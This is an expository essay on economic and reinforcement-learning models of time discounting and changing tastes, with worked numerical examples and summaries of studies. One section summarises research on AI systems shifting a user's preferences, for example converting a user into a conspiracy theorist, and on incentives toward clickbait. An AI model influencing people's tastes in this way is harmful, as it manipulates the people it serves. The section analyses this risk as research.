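The number η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the first day's preferences determine all later choices, and at η = 0 each day's choice depends only on that day's preferences. With g = 0.9 again, the agent plays once and then always works if η is above 0.9. At η = 0.75 it plays for two days before it starts working, and below 0.6 it never works.

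Pitis also tries the method on a person whose tastes change. Over the first ten steps, this person gradually stops caring about constant play and comes to value occasional play, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 only after a long enough break.

| η | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
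| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98 the first planner loses almost nothing, but the agent doesn't act on the new taste until some forty steps after the drift has ended. At η = 0.9 the delay is much shorter, but the first planner loses about 3 per cent. The agent is no longer strictly consistent, and the axioms don't determine which η it should use.

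They don't determine g either, which Pitis flags as an important gap. When the agent remembers its weights, g rescales them all equally, so the daily choice between work and play stays the same. Under historical discounting, g does affect that choice. To ever settle down to work, the agent needs an η above 0.6 when g = 0.9, and above 0.667 when g = 1.

### A factor that depends on the state and the action

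A discount factor can also belong to what the agent is doing now, as in the formula that Pitis derived from axioms in 2019. With the state s and the action a written in, the formula is

value = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected value of what follows),

where R is the reward and Γ (capital gamma) is the factor. Unlike the factor for a good, Γ(s, a) leaves the reward for the current step alone and scales everything that comes afterwards.

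Suppose A has a factor of 0.5 and B a factor of 0.9 in this new sense. If the factors are chances of survival, A is a pleasure with a one-in-two risk of death. If F is the value of the future that follows, a step in A is worth 10 + 0.5F and a step in B is worth 6 + 0.9F, so the agent prefers A when F is below 10 and B when F is above 10. Delaying both options by the same number of steps multiplies both values by the same positive number, so the ranking depends on what comes after the step and not on how far away the step is.

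Such an agent can still switch from B to A during its life. Suppose it has three steps left and chooses freely at each. On the last step it takes A for 10, because nothing follows. With two steps left, the total is 15 whether it starts with A or B. With three steps left, B is worth 6 + 13.5 = 19.5 and A is worth 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, so it starts with B. The agent plans the switch to A at the outset and never regrets it.

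Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show what a single fixed discount factor leaves out. Three parallel paths run along the cliff forever. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Jumping immediately from the middle path to the low one is worth 80, and jumping one step later is worth 70. Going from the high path to the low one as fast as possible is worth 70, and starting one step later is worth 60.

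No model with one state for each path and a fixed γ can match these numbers. For the delayed jump from the middle path to be worth 70, the reward for a step along that path must be 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever is worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path, for every γ below 1. But in the walker's utilities, it is worth 50 less. With γ = 0.9, for example, the model's values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one.

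The utilities fit if each path has its own discount factor. On the high path, one step of delay lowers the walker's utility from 70 to 60, halfway to the 50 that staying forever is worth, so the factor is 0.5. On the middle path, one step lowers it from 80 to 70, and staying forever is worth 0, so the factor is 0.875. The two factors must differ to match the utilities, although nothing about the walker's preferences looks irrational.

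The extra freedom matters less if the agent always acts optimally. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the value of the best policy and of every one-step departure from it. In the cliff example, a fixed γ of 0.9 correctly has the walker descend at once, but it goes wrong when the best plan isn't available. Suppose a landslide closes the low path. By the walker's own utilities, staying on the high path is worth 50, and jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2. The fixed-factor model values these options at −30 and −20, so a walker who followed it would jump.

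Even where Γ exceeds 1, the agent must still discount in the long run. In Pitis's example, the walker trips on the high path half the time and slides to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. The factor for trying to stay on the high path is 1.2, so the value U of trying satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 40), which gives U = 182.5. A walker who never tripped would collect an infinite discounted total, but the probability of never tripping is zero.

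### What Bowling and colleagues' axioms require

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when rewards with positional weights of this sort can represent a set of goals. The hypothesis in the title, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that maximising a total of numerical rewards captures everything we mean by goals. They start from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. To the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms they add one called temporal γ-indifference. It concerns a single step t, which comes before one of two histories, H or K. The agent must be indifferent between these two gambles:

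- t followed by H with probability 1/(1 + γ), and K on its own otherwise;
- t followed by K with probability 1/(1 + γ), and H on its own otherwise.

The condition determines how much the extra step shrinks the gap in value between H and K. If H is worth 10, K is worth 6, γ is 0.9 and t has no reward, then t followed by H is worth 9, t followed by K is worth 5.4, and both gambles have an expected value of 7.58. At γ = 1 the probabilities are equal, and the agent doesn't mind which history the extra step delays.

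The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that every history starting with step t has the value r(t) + γ(t) × (value of the rest). For the discount factor to be constant, the axiom must hold with the same γ for every step. If γ can vary with the step, the condition is much weaker. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ can be any positive number, the condition is equivalent to a "memoryless" axiom that earlier researchers had proposed. Under this axiom, the agent prefers H to K if and only if it prefers t followed by H to t followed by K.

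An agent with one factor for each good violates even this weaker condition. It prefers getting A now to getting B now, but prefers getting B after a one-step wait to getting A after the same wait. Rewards and positive state-dependent factors can represent these preferences only if the rewards also depend on the past or the date. Without the fifth axiom, a reward always exists in a trivial sense, as the change in utility at each step, but calculating it may require remembering the entire history.

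### A factor that changes with age

An agent can also depart from the standard model by discounting everything exponentially at any given moment, but with a factor that changes as it gets older. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, describe an agent that can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its factor is 0.95, so the 110 is equivalent to 104.5 at step 3, and the agent plans to wait. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, so the 110 is equivalent to only 82.5 at step 3, and the agent wants the 100.

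| Judged at | Factor | Value of 100 at step 3 | Value of 110 at step 4 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.95 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 110 |
| Step 1 | 0.75 | 56.3 | 46.4 | 100 |

The preference switches when the factor falls below 100/110, or about 0.909. At step 0 the agent would wait for the 110 however close the 100 was, and at step 1 it would never wait. A hyperbolic agent can give both answers on the same day, depending on how close the 100 is. This agent's ranking of two states on the same date doesn't change, because both factors are positive.

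Gan and colleagues suggest that people may start life with low discount factors and think more about the future as they grow older. A young person could see this in their elders and expect to change in the same way, yet still want immediate rewards. This raises the question of what an agent should do if it knows how its discount factor will change but can't commit its later selves to a plan.

The proposed solution is again an equilibrium between successive selves, here called players. Each player chooses the action at one step and discounts all later rewards by its own factor. The equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that no player could do better in any state by changing only its own action.

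In the worked example, the first player has a factor of 0.1 and all later ones have 0.8. If the first player could set the whole plan, it would stay in the starting state forever. The later players, who are more patient, would leave that state by a move that gives no immediate reward. The first player can't stop the next one from making that move, so it takes a third option, which gives a reward of 4 now and leads to a state with a reward of 3 at every later step. The first player values this option at 4.33. Neither an agent with a constant factor of 0.1 nor one with 0.8 would choose it from the starting state. An observer who assumed a constant factor would have trouble explaining the choice.

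Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium exists but give no procedure for finding one. Gan and colleagues give a procedure for discount factors that converge to a limit, provided that the limit is not one of a finite set of values at which materially different policies tie as best. All players from some step T onwards can then use the same policy, and the calculation works backwards from T to the first player.

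Computing an equilibrium can take very long. Even if the discount factor keeps one value until step T and is 0 afterwards, deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which means that in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. That description can be short even when T is enormous, because T takes only a few digits to write down. With a constant factor, standard methods find an optimal policy quickly. People with changing factors presumably don't compute the equilibrium, so it is better as a standard for a fully foresighted agent than as a prediction of what people do.

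### Averaging several exponential discounters

When a group pools its members' preferences, several constant factors can combine into weights that no single factor produces. Take a household of two, one member with a factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, which gives each reward the average of their two weights:

| Delay | Impatient member | Patient member | Average | Average as a share of the one a step earlier |
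|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

The household's impatience declines with delay. An extra step of waiting reduces a reward's value by 30 per cent at first and by about 10 per cent after ten steps. Each figure in the last column is an average of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by how much each member still values a reward at that delay. The impatient member's weight quickly falls to almost nothing as the delay grows, so the average approaches the patient member's factor of 0.9.

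If the household is offered 10 now or 13 a step later, it values the options at 10 and 9.1 and takes the 10. If both are ten steps further off, it values them at 1.75 and 2.04 and prefers to wait for the 13. Neither member alone switches, because the impatient one always takes the 10 and the patient one always waits for the 13.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in general that a weighted average of exponential discount functions with different factors has present bias. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) retells their example of a household whose members, Constantine and Patience, are each time-consistent, and extends the result to members who don't discount exponentially. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also finds diminishing impatience in the collective preferences it constructs.

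The result depends on how the group averages. If the household multiplied the two weights at each delay and took the square root, it would get powers of 0.671, which is ordinary exponential discounting. A geometric average can still show declining impatience if the functions being averaged already do. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, show that discount functions with declining impatience are equivalent to geometric averages of generalised quasi-hyperbolic ones. They also derive such functions from exponential discounters through a "parimutuel" method of aggregation.

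Average weights are still positive, so a household whose members agree about the rewards never reverses its ranking of A and B when both arrive on the same date. The ranking can reverse if the members disagree. For example, if the impatient member cares only about A and the patient one only about B, adding up their values gives A a factor of 0.5 and B a factor of 0.9, the same factors as the agent at the start of this section has. The procrastinator is likewise equivalent to a household with one member who only wants to play and another who only wants to work.

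A single person who is unsure about risk can arrive at the same average. Suppose the chance that a reward survives each step is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the person thinks both equally likely. The expected weights are then those in the table. This is a two-valued version of Sozou's argument about unknown risks. After the reward has survived one step, the person should raise the probability of the safer case from 50 to 64 per cent. The expected chance of surviving the next step is then 0.76, as the table implies, so the person keeps to the original plan.

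A household learns nothing of this kind as time passes, so it gives its members equal weight again at every step and abandons its plans. To stay consistent, it would have to shift weight to the patient member as if it were updating a belief, from 50 to 64 per cent after one step. Pitis makes the same adjustment by carrying weights forward. The impatient member has little reason to agree to this, because their weight would fall below 0.3 per cent after ten steps.

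## Rewards that themselves change

When A and B had separate discount factors and the agent counted from a fixed date, the result was the same as a fall in the reward of A. A model can also let rewards change directly. A dated reward, r_t(s), may depend on the date t as well as on the state s. The value formula otherwise stays the same:

V_t = r_t(s_t) + γ r_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) + γ² r_{t+2}(s_{t+2}) + …

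A table with a row for each date and a column for each state shows what this adds. Here a person likes A best at first but tires of it:

| Date | A | B | Dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | −5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | −5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −5 |

With a fixed reward r(s), discounting from date 0 by a positive factor produces only tables in which every row is the first row times a positive weight. With γ = 0.9, for example, the second row would be 9, 5.4 and −4.5. A negative factor reverses the whole ranking in every other row. Neither kind of factor can produce the table above, because from date 1 to date 2 the reward for A is multiplied by 0.4 and the rewards for the other two states are multiplied by 1.

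Adding the same number to every entry in a row doesn't affect comparisons on that date, so only the gaps between states matter. Between dates 1 and 2, the gap between A and B goes from 4 to −2, a multiplier of −0.5, while the gap between B and the dentist stays at 11, a multiplier of 1. A single weight would multiply both gaps by the same number, so it can't produce both changes.

Someone who uses this table at every date is time-consistent. At date 0 they know that they will prefer B from date 2 onwards. If they can choose freely at each date, they plan A, A, B, B and keep to it. Someone who instead expects today's taste to last plans A for all four dates and changes the plan at date 2. A model of this second person needs rewards that depend on two dates, when the state occurs and when the person judges it.

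This kind of foresight seems uncommon. *Preference Discovery* cites Loewenstein and Adler, who found that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes. It also cites Kahneman and Snell, who noted that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate.

### Putting the date or the past into the state

A model can represent the same preferences with fixed rewards if its states contain more detail. For the person who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, four states are enough, one for each combination of shirt colour and weekend or weekday. Suppose the preferred colour has a reward of 10 and the other has a reward of 6. The rewards of the four states never change, and the person's taste seems to change only if the states leave out whether it is a weekend.

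If a dollar is worth 1 unit, paying a dollar to swap shirts on Saturday brings 4 extra units on each of two days, so the person gains by it. The state can include mood in the same way, with "crisps when hungry" and "crisps when full" as separate states. But a person can predict hunger only with some probability, unlike the day of the week.

The state can also include the past, as it does for Lattimore and Hutter's pizza-and-pasta diner. Suppose pizza has a reward of 10 and pasta 6, and a repeated meal loses 5:

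| Tonight | After pizza | After pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 5 | 10 |
| Pasta | 6 | 1 |

The diner alternates, earning an average reward of 8 a night, whereas pizza every night would earn 5. A model in which pizza is better on even dates and pasta on odd ones fits the same orders. The two models' predictions differ if the restaurant runs out of pizza on an even date and the diner eats pasta instead. The next night, a diner whose tastes depend on previous meals wants pizza, while one whose tastes depend on the date wants pasta again.

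Lattimore and Hutter mention an earlier argument that explicit discount weights are unnecessary, because the description of the environment can already include a preference for early or late rewards and the risk of waiting. If state A is worth 10 to an undiscounted agent today, 9 tomorrow and 8.1 the day after, and the value of every other state falls at the same rate, the agent behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter find this approach elegant and note that it can represent far more complex preferences than discount weights can. Its drawback is that whoever controls the agent loses a simple way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

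Enlarging the state doesn't help when the ranking depends on the moment of judgement. If a person judges Saturday's shirt differently on Wednesday than on Saturday, adding detail to the description of Saturday won't reconcile the two judgements, because both are about the same event. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* makes the related point that preferences should compare possible worlds and not depend on where or when in a world someone is.

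### Habits and acquired tastes

In the pizza example only the last meal matters, but many tastes build up slowly. Economists model them with a stock of past experience. Let H_t be a person's stock of experience with B, of which a share λ (lambda) survives each step:

H_{t+1} = λH_t + x_t, where x_t is 1 if the person is in B at date t and 0 otherwise

reward of B at date t = 6 + bH_t

The number b sets how strongly experience affects the reward. With λ = 0.5 and b = 3, a person who starts with no experience and stays in B gets rewards of 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25, approaching 12. If A is always worth 10, B is worth more from the third step on. The taste also fades without practice. Someone whose reward from B has reached almost 12 would find it worth only about 9 after one step away.

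A person who looks only at the current step never acquires this taste, because the first step in B costs 4 units. For a person who looks further ahead, the comparison between staying in A forever and staying in B forever is

A: 10/(1 − γ)

B: 12/(1 − γ) − 6/(1 − γ/2)

B is better if γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 100 and B about 109. The discount factor therefore determines whether the person ever comes to prefer B, but experience, not discounting, changes the preference.

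If b is negative, experience makes the next step less rewarding. With a separate stock for each food, λ = 0 and b = −5, the formula describes the pizza-and-pasta diner. Day (1985), in *Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, shows that preferences that depend on experience can produce cyclic or irregular sequences of rational choices, and proposes this as an explanation for ordinary variety and addictive binges. He also shows that such preferences can destabilise a market in which prices adjust, even if the same preferences are stable in a fixed environment and the same market is stable when preferences are fixed.

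### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

The habit formula can describe a person whose tastes never change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On their account, what people value is not the goods they buy but the things they produce with those goods, their time and their skills. Music is their main example. A person's utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on the time spent listening, t_m, and on a stock of "music capital", S_m:

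M = M(t_m, S_m)

The capital at any date depends on earlier appreciation and on education. As this capital grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. The person then consumes more appreciation, for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls.

In the habit example, we can say that a step in B produces 6 + 3H units of appreciation, each always worth 1. The rewards and choices are the same as before, but the taste for appreciation is constant. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that one could instead say the marginal utility of time spent on music rises with exposure.

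Stigler and Becker defend their wording by pointing to the predictions it yields. In their account, heroin produces euphoria but uses up the capital that makes later doses effective. Suppose one dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 later. A user who then settles for 8 units needs 1.6 doses, so heroin use rises while euphoria falls. This happens only if the user's demand for euphoria responds weakly to its cost. They infer that taxes should have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods and a relatively large effect on their use of beneficially addictive ones.

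They are also sceptical of discounting, because they regard time preference as a kind of taste change. A person who discounts 1984 gives it more and more weight as it approaches. They say that the assumption of stable preferences, applied consistently, implies a discount rate of zero. But a constant positive factor never reorders two things the person might have in that year. They object to a change in how much a whole year matters, which is different from the change in a person who tires of A.

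Some changes fit the stable-taste account badly. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a person who gives up racist preferences after bonding with a neighbour. They challenge the standard view that a rational agent's fundamental preferences are fixed and that only new information changes what the agent prefers to do. The businessman presumably already knew that charities help people, so learning this would not explain his change.

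In Dietrich and List's model, an option has a value on each of several dimensions, but only some dimensions motivate a person at a given time. The option's utility is the sum of its values on those dimensions. Suppose that running the firm for profit has a value of 8 on profit and 1 on charity, while giving the profits away has values of 2 and 9. When only profit motivates the businessman, the totals are 8 and 2. When charity motivates him too, they are 9 and 11, so his preference reverses without any change in his beliefs. Dietrich and List add that a dimension can also stop motivating someone. A poor person who grows rich may stop caring about poverty while still knowing everything they knew about it.

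A defender of stable tastes could answer that the crash changed the businessman's capacity to get satisfaction from charity. Unless someone can measure that capacity separately, the same answer could be given for any change in behaviour. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, sorts the possible explanations into three models. The first explains every change in preference by new information. The second also allows changes in a person's prior beliefs, and the third adds changes in fundamental desires.

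Whether a taste or a capacity has changed may not matter for predicting behaviour, but it can matter for deciding what to do. If the person who tires of A has always wanted enjoyment, and A provides less of it after date 1, then their earlier and later selves agree that A is worth 4 at date 2. But if they have come to value different things, those selves disagree about what A is worth.

### Whose taste should guide a binding plan?

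Suppose the person in the opening table must choose at date 0 between A for all four dates and B for all four. They can't change later, and γ is 1. A third plan, A for two dates and then B, would be available only if they could switch:

| Taste used to judge | A throughout | B throughout | A twice, then B twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste, applied to all dates | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Each date's own taste | 28 | 24 | 32 |
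| Final taste, applied to all dates | 16 | 24 | 20 |

A is better when judged by present taste or by the taste held at each date, while B is better when judged by final taste. Free switching would yield 32 units by the taste held at each date, 4 more than the better binding plan. But a person at date 0 who cares only about their present taste would give up as much as 8 units to stop their later self from switching.

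The discount factor can't settle the disagreement. By present taste, A leads by 4 on every date, and by final taste B leads by 2, so every positive γ leaves both verdicts unchanged. If each date's own taste judges that date, the lead of A is

4 + 4γ − 2γ² − 2γ³ = (1 + γ)(4 − 2γ²)

This is positive for every γ below √2, or about 1.41, so only a person who gave much more weight to later dates than to earlier ones would choose B by this rule. The choice also depends on how long the new taste lasts. With γ = 1, the rule favors B if the taste lasts more than four dates, and with γ = 0.9 it has to last at least seven.

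Economists who study changing tastes, among them Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, usually compare naive and sophisticated agents. The difference matters most when an early step changes both a person's taste and what they will do next, as with an addictive drug:

| Outcome | Taste before trying the drug | Taste after trying it |
|---|---|---|
| Try it once and stop | 10 | 3 |
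| Never try it | 6 | – |
| Keep using it | 0 | 8 |

The naive person tries the drug, intending to stop, but then keeps using it, an outcome worth 0 by their original taste. The sophisticated person predicts this and never tries it. Hyperbolic agents abandon plans in a similar way because of their discount weights, but the naive person does so only because their rewards have changed.

Researchers often use one name for both cases. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists refer to changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, such as by continuing to procrastinate. A paper about "changing tastes" may therefore concern changing weights on dates rather than a new ranking of states. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) study a setting with a single good and give two sufficient conditions under which naive and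 sophisticated people make the same plan and one unchanging utility function can represent it.

Predicting how a later self will behave doesn't settle how much that self's tastes should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should combine their current beliefs with a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. He writes in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child. He might have preferred to remain child-free given his values at the time, but to have a child given the values he would have as a parent. He proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. On his project page at the University of Bristol, he likens combining those values to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level.

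In the four-date example, suppose we value every date by a weighted average of the two tastes, with weight w on the earlier taste and 1 − w on the later one. The average reward of A is then 4 + 6w on each date, so the person should choose A if w is above one third. With equal weights, A is worth 7 on every date and B is worth 6. For a binding choice, the totals are 28 for A and 24 for B, the same as when we value each date by the taste the person has on that date.

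The two rules give different answers once switching is possible. By the equal average, A throughout is worth 28 and switching to B is worth only 26, so the person should stay in A at dates 2 and 3, even though they will prefer B then. Someone who finds this wrong could reply that each self should judge only the dates it lives through, which brings back the total of 32 for switching. But people do care about times other than their own present, as when a parent saves for a child's later life. Pettigrew proposes aggregating the utilities of states specific enough to include everything that any of the selves cares about. Setting the weights remains the hardest part, and he devotes most of the book to it.

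### Plans that alter tastes

In the example so far, A loses its appeal at date 2 whatever the person does. When the choice affects later tastes, a person's final tastes become an unreliable guide to what to choose. Suppose someone who emigrates comes to value life abroad at 10 and life at home at 4, and these values are reversed for someone who stays. Each would look back and approve of their own decision, so the fact that they will be glad they emigrated is no reason to go.

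The problem is more serious when someone else can influence how a person's preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that act for people whose preferences the systems can influence. They represent the person as having a "cognitive state", θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function.

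In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates each exposure at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is zero after the second step and positive from the third. Scoring by his final preferences is worse, because the system then has a reason to convert him even if it acts only once.

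Judging everything by Bob's initial taste would protect him here, but this rule can also fail. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will act to keep him one. Serving a person's initial taste can also cause them to lose it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system motivates him to become one, but he then dislikes the life and rates it at −10 a step. By his initial taste, the system should still encourage him to continue.

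After adding θ to the state, the modeller still has to choose which taste should count before using the enlarged table to plan. The table would need a number for "in A, while preferring B". In the four-date example, that number is 10 by the present taste and 4 by the later one.

Adjusting the discount factor also cannot remove the incentive to alter people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues study planning horizons rather than discount factors, but a low γ has much the same effect as a short horizon. They prove a result for a class of models in which a taste can change only once. In these models, a system that serves whatever taste a person has at each moment will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the long-run average reward is higher after the change. Shortening the horizon discourages such influence but encourages clickbait, which pleases people immediately and erodes their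 trust later.

Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0 and that time goes on forever. Exposing Bob at every step is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive if γ is above 1/2. If clickbait brings a gain of 2 now and a loss of 1 at every later step, it is worth 2 − γ/(1 − γ), which is positive if γ is below 2/3. No discount factor avoids both, because γ would have to be at most 1/2 and at least 2/3.

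Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including the three in the four-date example. They liken recommender systems trained on clicks to the rule that evaluates each moment by the person's taste at that moment, and the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers to the final-taste rule. Another rule allows the system to act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every taste the person could come to have. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the person in A for all four dates. Replacing A with B on any date is then worse by 4 under the earlier taste, so the system may not do it. It could move the person to a new state worth 11 by the earlier taste and 7 by the later one, but such options may be rare.

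They conclude that all eight rules either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Can dated rewards explain everything?

Rewards that depend on the date can fit any behaviour. For any sequence of states an agent passes through, we can assign a reward of 1 to the state it occupies on each date and 0 to every other state on that date. The agent has then followed its best plan for every positive γ. The same construction works if each state contains the whole past. Stigler and Becker were objecting to this flexibility when they complained of the "endless degrees of freedom" that changing tastes provide.

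If rewards can take any value on any date, the discount factor is redundant, because a modeller can multiply each r_t(s) by γ^t and then set the discount factor to 1 without changing any choice. The discount factor has a definite meaning only when the model restricts how rewards on different dates are related.

nostalgebraist raises a similar objection to preferences over complete histories. Someone could have nonsensical preferences that look different at every moment, and a theory that treats each history as a single unit would find nothing wrong with them. The commenter with the shirts replied that realistic preferences ignore most details of history, which leaves room for contradictions. Suppose that for next Monday this person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt, trade it for a yellow one and then a green one, and pay a dollar to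 get the red one back. No dated reward can represent these preferences, because three numbers cannot each be higher than the next in a circle.

Consistency within each date is a weak requirement, and useful models add stronger ones. An unrestricted table for three states over 365 dates has 1,095 entries. If the taste changes only once, seven numbers are enough: three rewards before the change, three after it and the date of the change. The weekend rule needs six numbers for three shirts. The habit model needs four numbers for A and B, however long the period is: the two starting rewards plus b and λ. It also makes the risky prediction that two people with the same history of B will value it equally.

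Tying a taste to something observable helps for the same reason. A model in which a person's taste depends on the day of the week or the last meal can be proved wrong. For example, one of the two pizza models must fail when the restaurant runs out. But a model based on an unobserved mood can fit any choice, because we can always assume a mood that would produce it. Stigler and Becker's capital is also unobserved, so we have to test their theory through what it implies about prices, incomes and past consumption.

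Dietrich and List restrict how a taste can change. With k dimensions there are 2^k possible sets of motivating dimensions, and without restrictions each set could have its own value function covering all k dimensions. Their axioms require a person to be indifferent between options that match on every motivating dimension. In the simple version, they also allow a newly motivating dimension to change a preference only between options that differ on it. If at least three dimensions matter, a person who meets these requirements needs only k value functions, each covering one dimension (three instead of eight when k = 3).

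The additive form limits how the businessman can rank his options. Suppose he could also keep half the profits, an option with a value of 5 on profit and 5 on charity. Before the crash, when only profit motivates him, he ranks it second, with a value of 5, compared with 8 for running the firm for profit and 2 for giving the profits away. If charity then begins to motivate him as well, the totals are 9 for running the firm for profit, 10 for keeping half and 11 for giving the profits away, so keeping half must still come second. If he put it first, either the values or the account of what now motivates him would be wrong.

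## Telling discounting from changed taste in observed choices

An observer who sees only a person's choices must infer the rewards and weights that produced them. The table shows which of four models can produce each of five patterns such an observer might see. In the first three models, the rewards are fixed and the agent measures delays from the present.

| Pattern of choices | One positive γ | Hyperbolic weights | One factor per good | Changing rewards |
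|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B whenever both come on the same date, at every delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, if A doesn't fade faster | Yes |
| B over A for a date a week off, but A over B when it comes | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the change is a surprise |
| 110 over 100 a day earlier when both are a month off, but 100 when it is immediate | No | Yes | No, since both are money | Yes |
| A on weekdays and B at weekends, with every plan kept | No | No | No | Yes |
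| A over B less reliably as the delay grows, but never less than half the time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The observer can't learn the size of γ from the first pattern, because A stays ahead for any positive γ. To estimate γ, the observer needs choices between rewards on different dates, such as B at delay 1 and A at delay 4, and the ratio of the two rewards. The observer can find that ratio from the lowest chance of A that the person would accept in place of a guaranteed B on the same date.

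If the rewards are fixed, the second pattern rules out every positive discount function that A and B share. The third rules out a single exponential factor only if the person's tastes, risks and circumstances were the same for both choices. For example, someone whose rent is due today may take the 100 now and still be willing to wait for 110 next month, even if γ stays at 0.99. Changing rewards fit all five patterns, but only because rewards that can vary by date can fit any behaviour.

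### Halevy's three properties

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that studies of reversals often conflate. Suppose a student names the amount, a, she would need to receive in a week to give up $100 now. In the same sitting, she names the amount, b, she would need to receive in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. When week 4 comes, she names the amount, c, she would need to receive a week later to give up $100 immediately.

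- Stationarity requires a = b. Her ranking depends on the amounts and the gap between the dates, and not on how far off both dates are.
- Time invariance requires a = c. She answers a question about "now or next week" in the same way whenever she hears it.
- Time consistency requires b = c. She ranks the same payments on the same dates in the same way before and after the four weeks have passed.

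Any two of these equations imply the third, and Halevy's general proof uses the same kind of substitution. Hyperbolic weights counted from the present are time-invariant, so an agent who has them and violates stationarity must also be time-inconsistent. Halevy notes that most of the literature assumed invariance without saying so.

Without that assumption, a reversal in one sitting does not show that anyone changed their mind. A student with a = 108, b = 103 and c = 103 is more impatient about this week than about week 4, perhaps because she is short of cash, but she keeps to her plan. Another student, with a = 103, b = 103 and c = 108, shows no reversal in the first sitting but later abandons her plan. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with an example in which a person's preferences about wine on day 10 violate stationarity, but the person never disagrees with their future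 self about that day.

### Halevy's experiment

Halevy measured all three amounts in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose repeatedly between $100 immediately and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later, and then made the same choices with both payments moved back four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again between immediate and delayed payments, without seeing their earlier answers. They knew from the start that a coin toss would decide whether the earlier or the later choice counted. In a second experiment the interval was five weeks, only the later choices counted, and the students didn't know in advance that they would face the same question again.

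| Properties that held | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

48 per cent of the students in the main experiment were time-consistent, as were 42 per cent in the second. Ignoring differences of one dollar raises the shares to 60 and 56 per cent.

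Students' answers in the first sitting predicted their later choices poorly. In the main experiment, 51 students gave different answers for the near and the distant payments, but 15 of them still kept to their plan. Of the 66 who gave the same answer for both, 25 changed it four weeks later. An observer who predicted that only the first group would change their minds would have been right about 77 of the 117 students, or about two thirds.

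The changes also showed no clear tendency towards impatience. Of the 61 students who changed their answers, 37 became more impatient, a share Halevy could not distinguish statistically from half. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi likewise found no more shifts towards impatience than towards patience when they asked people about money twice.

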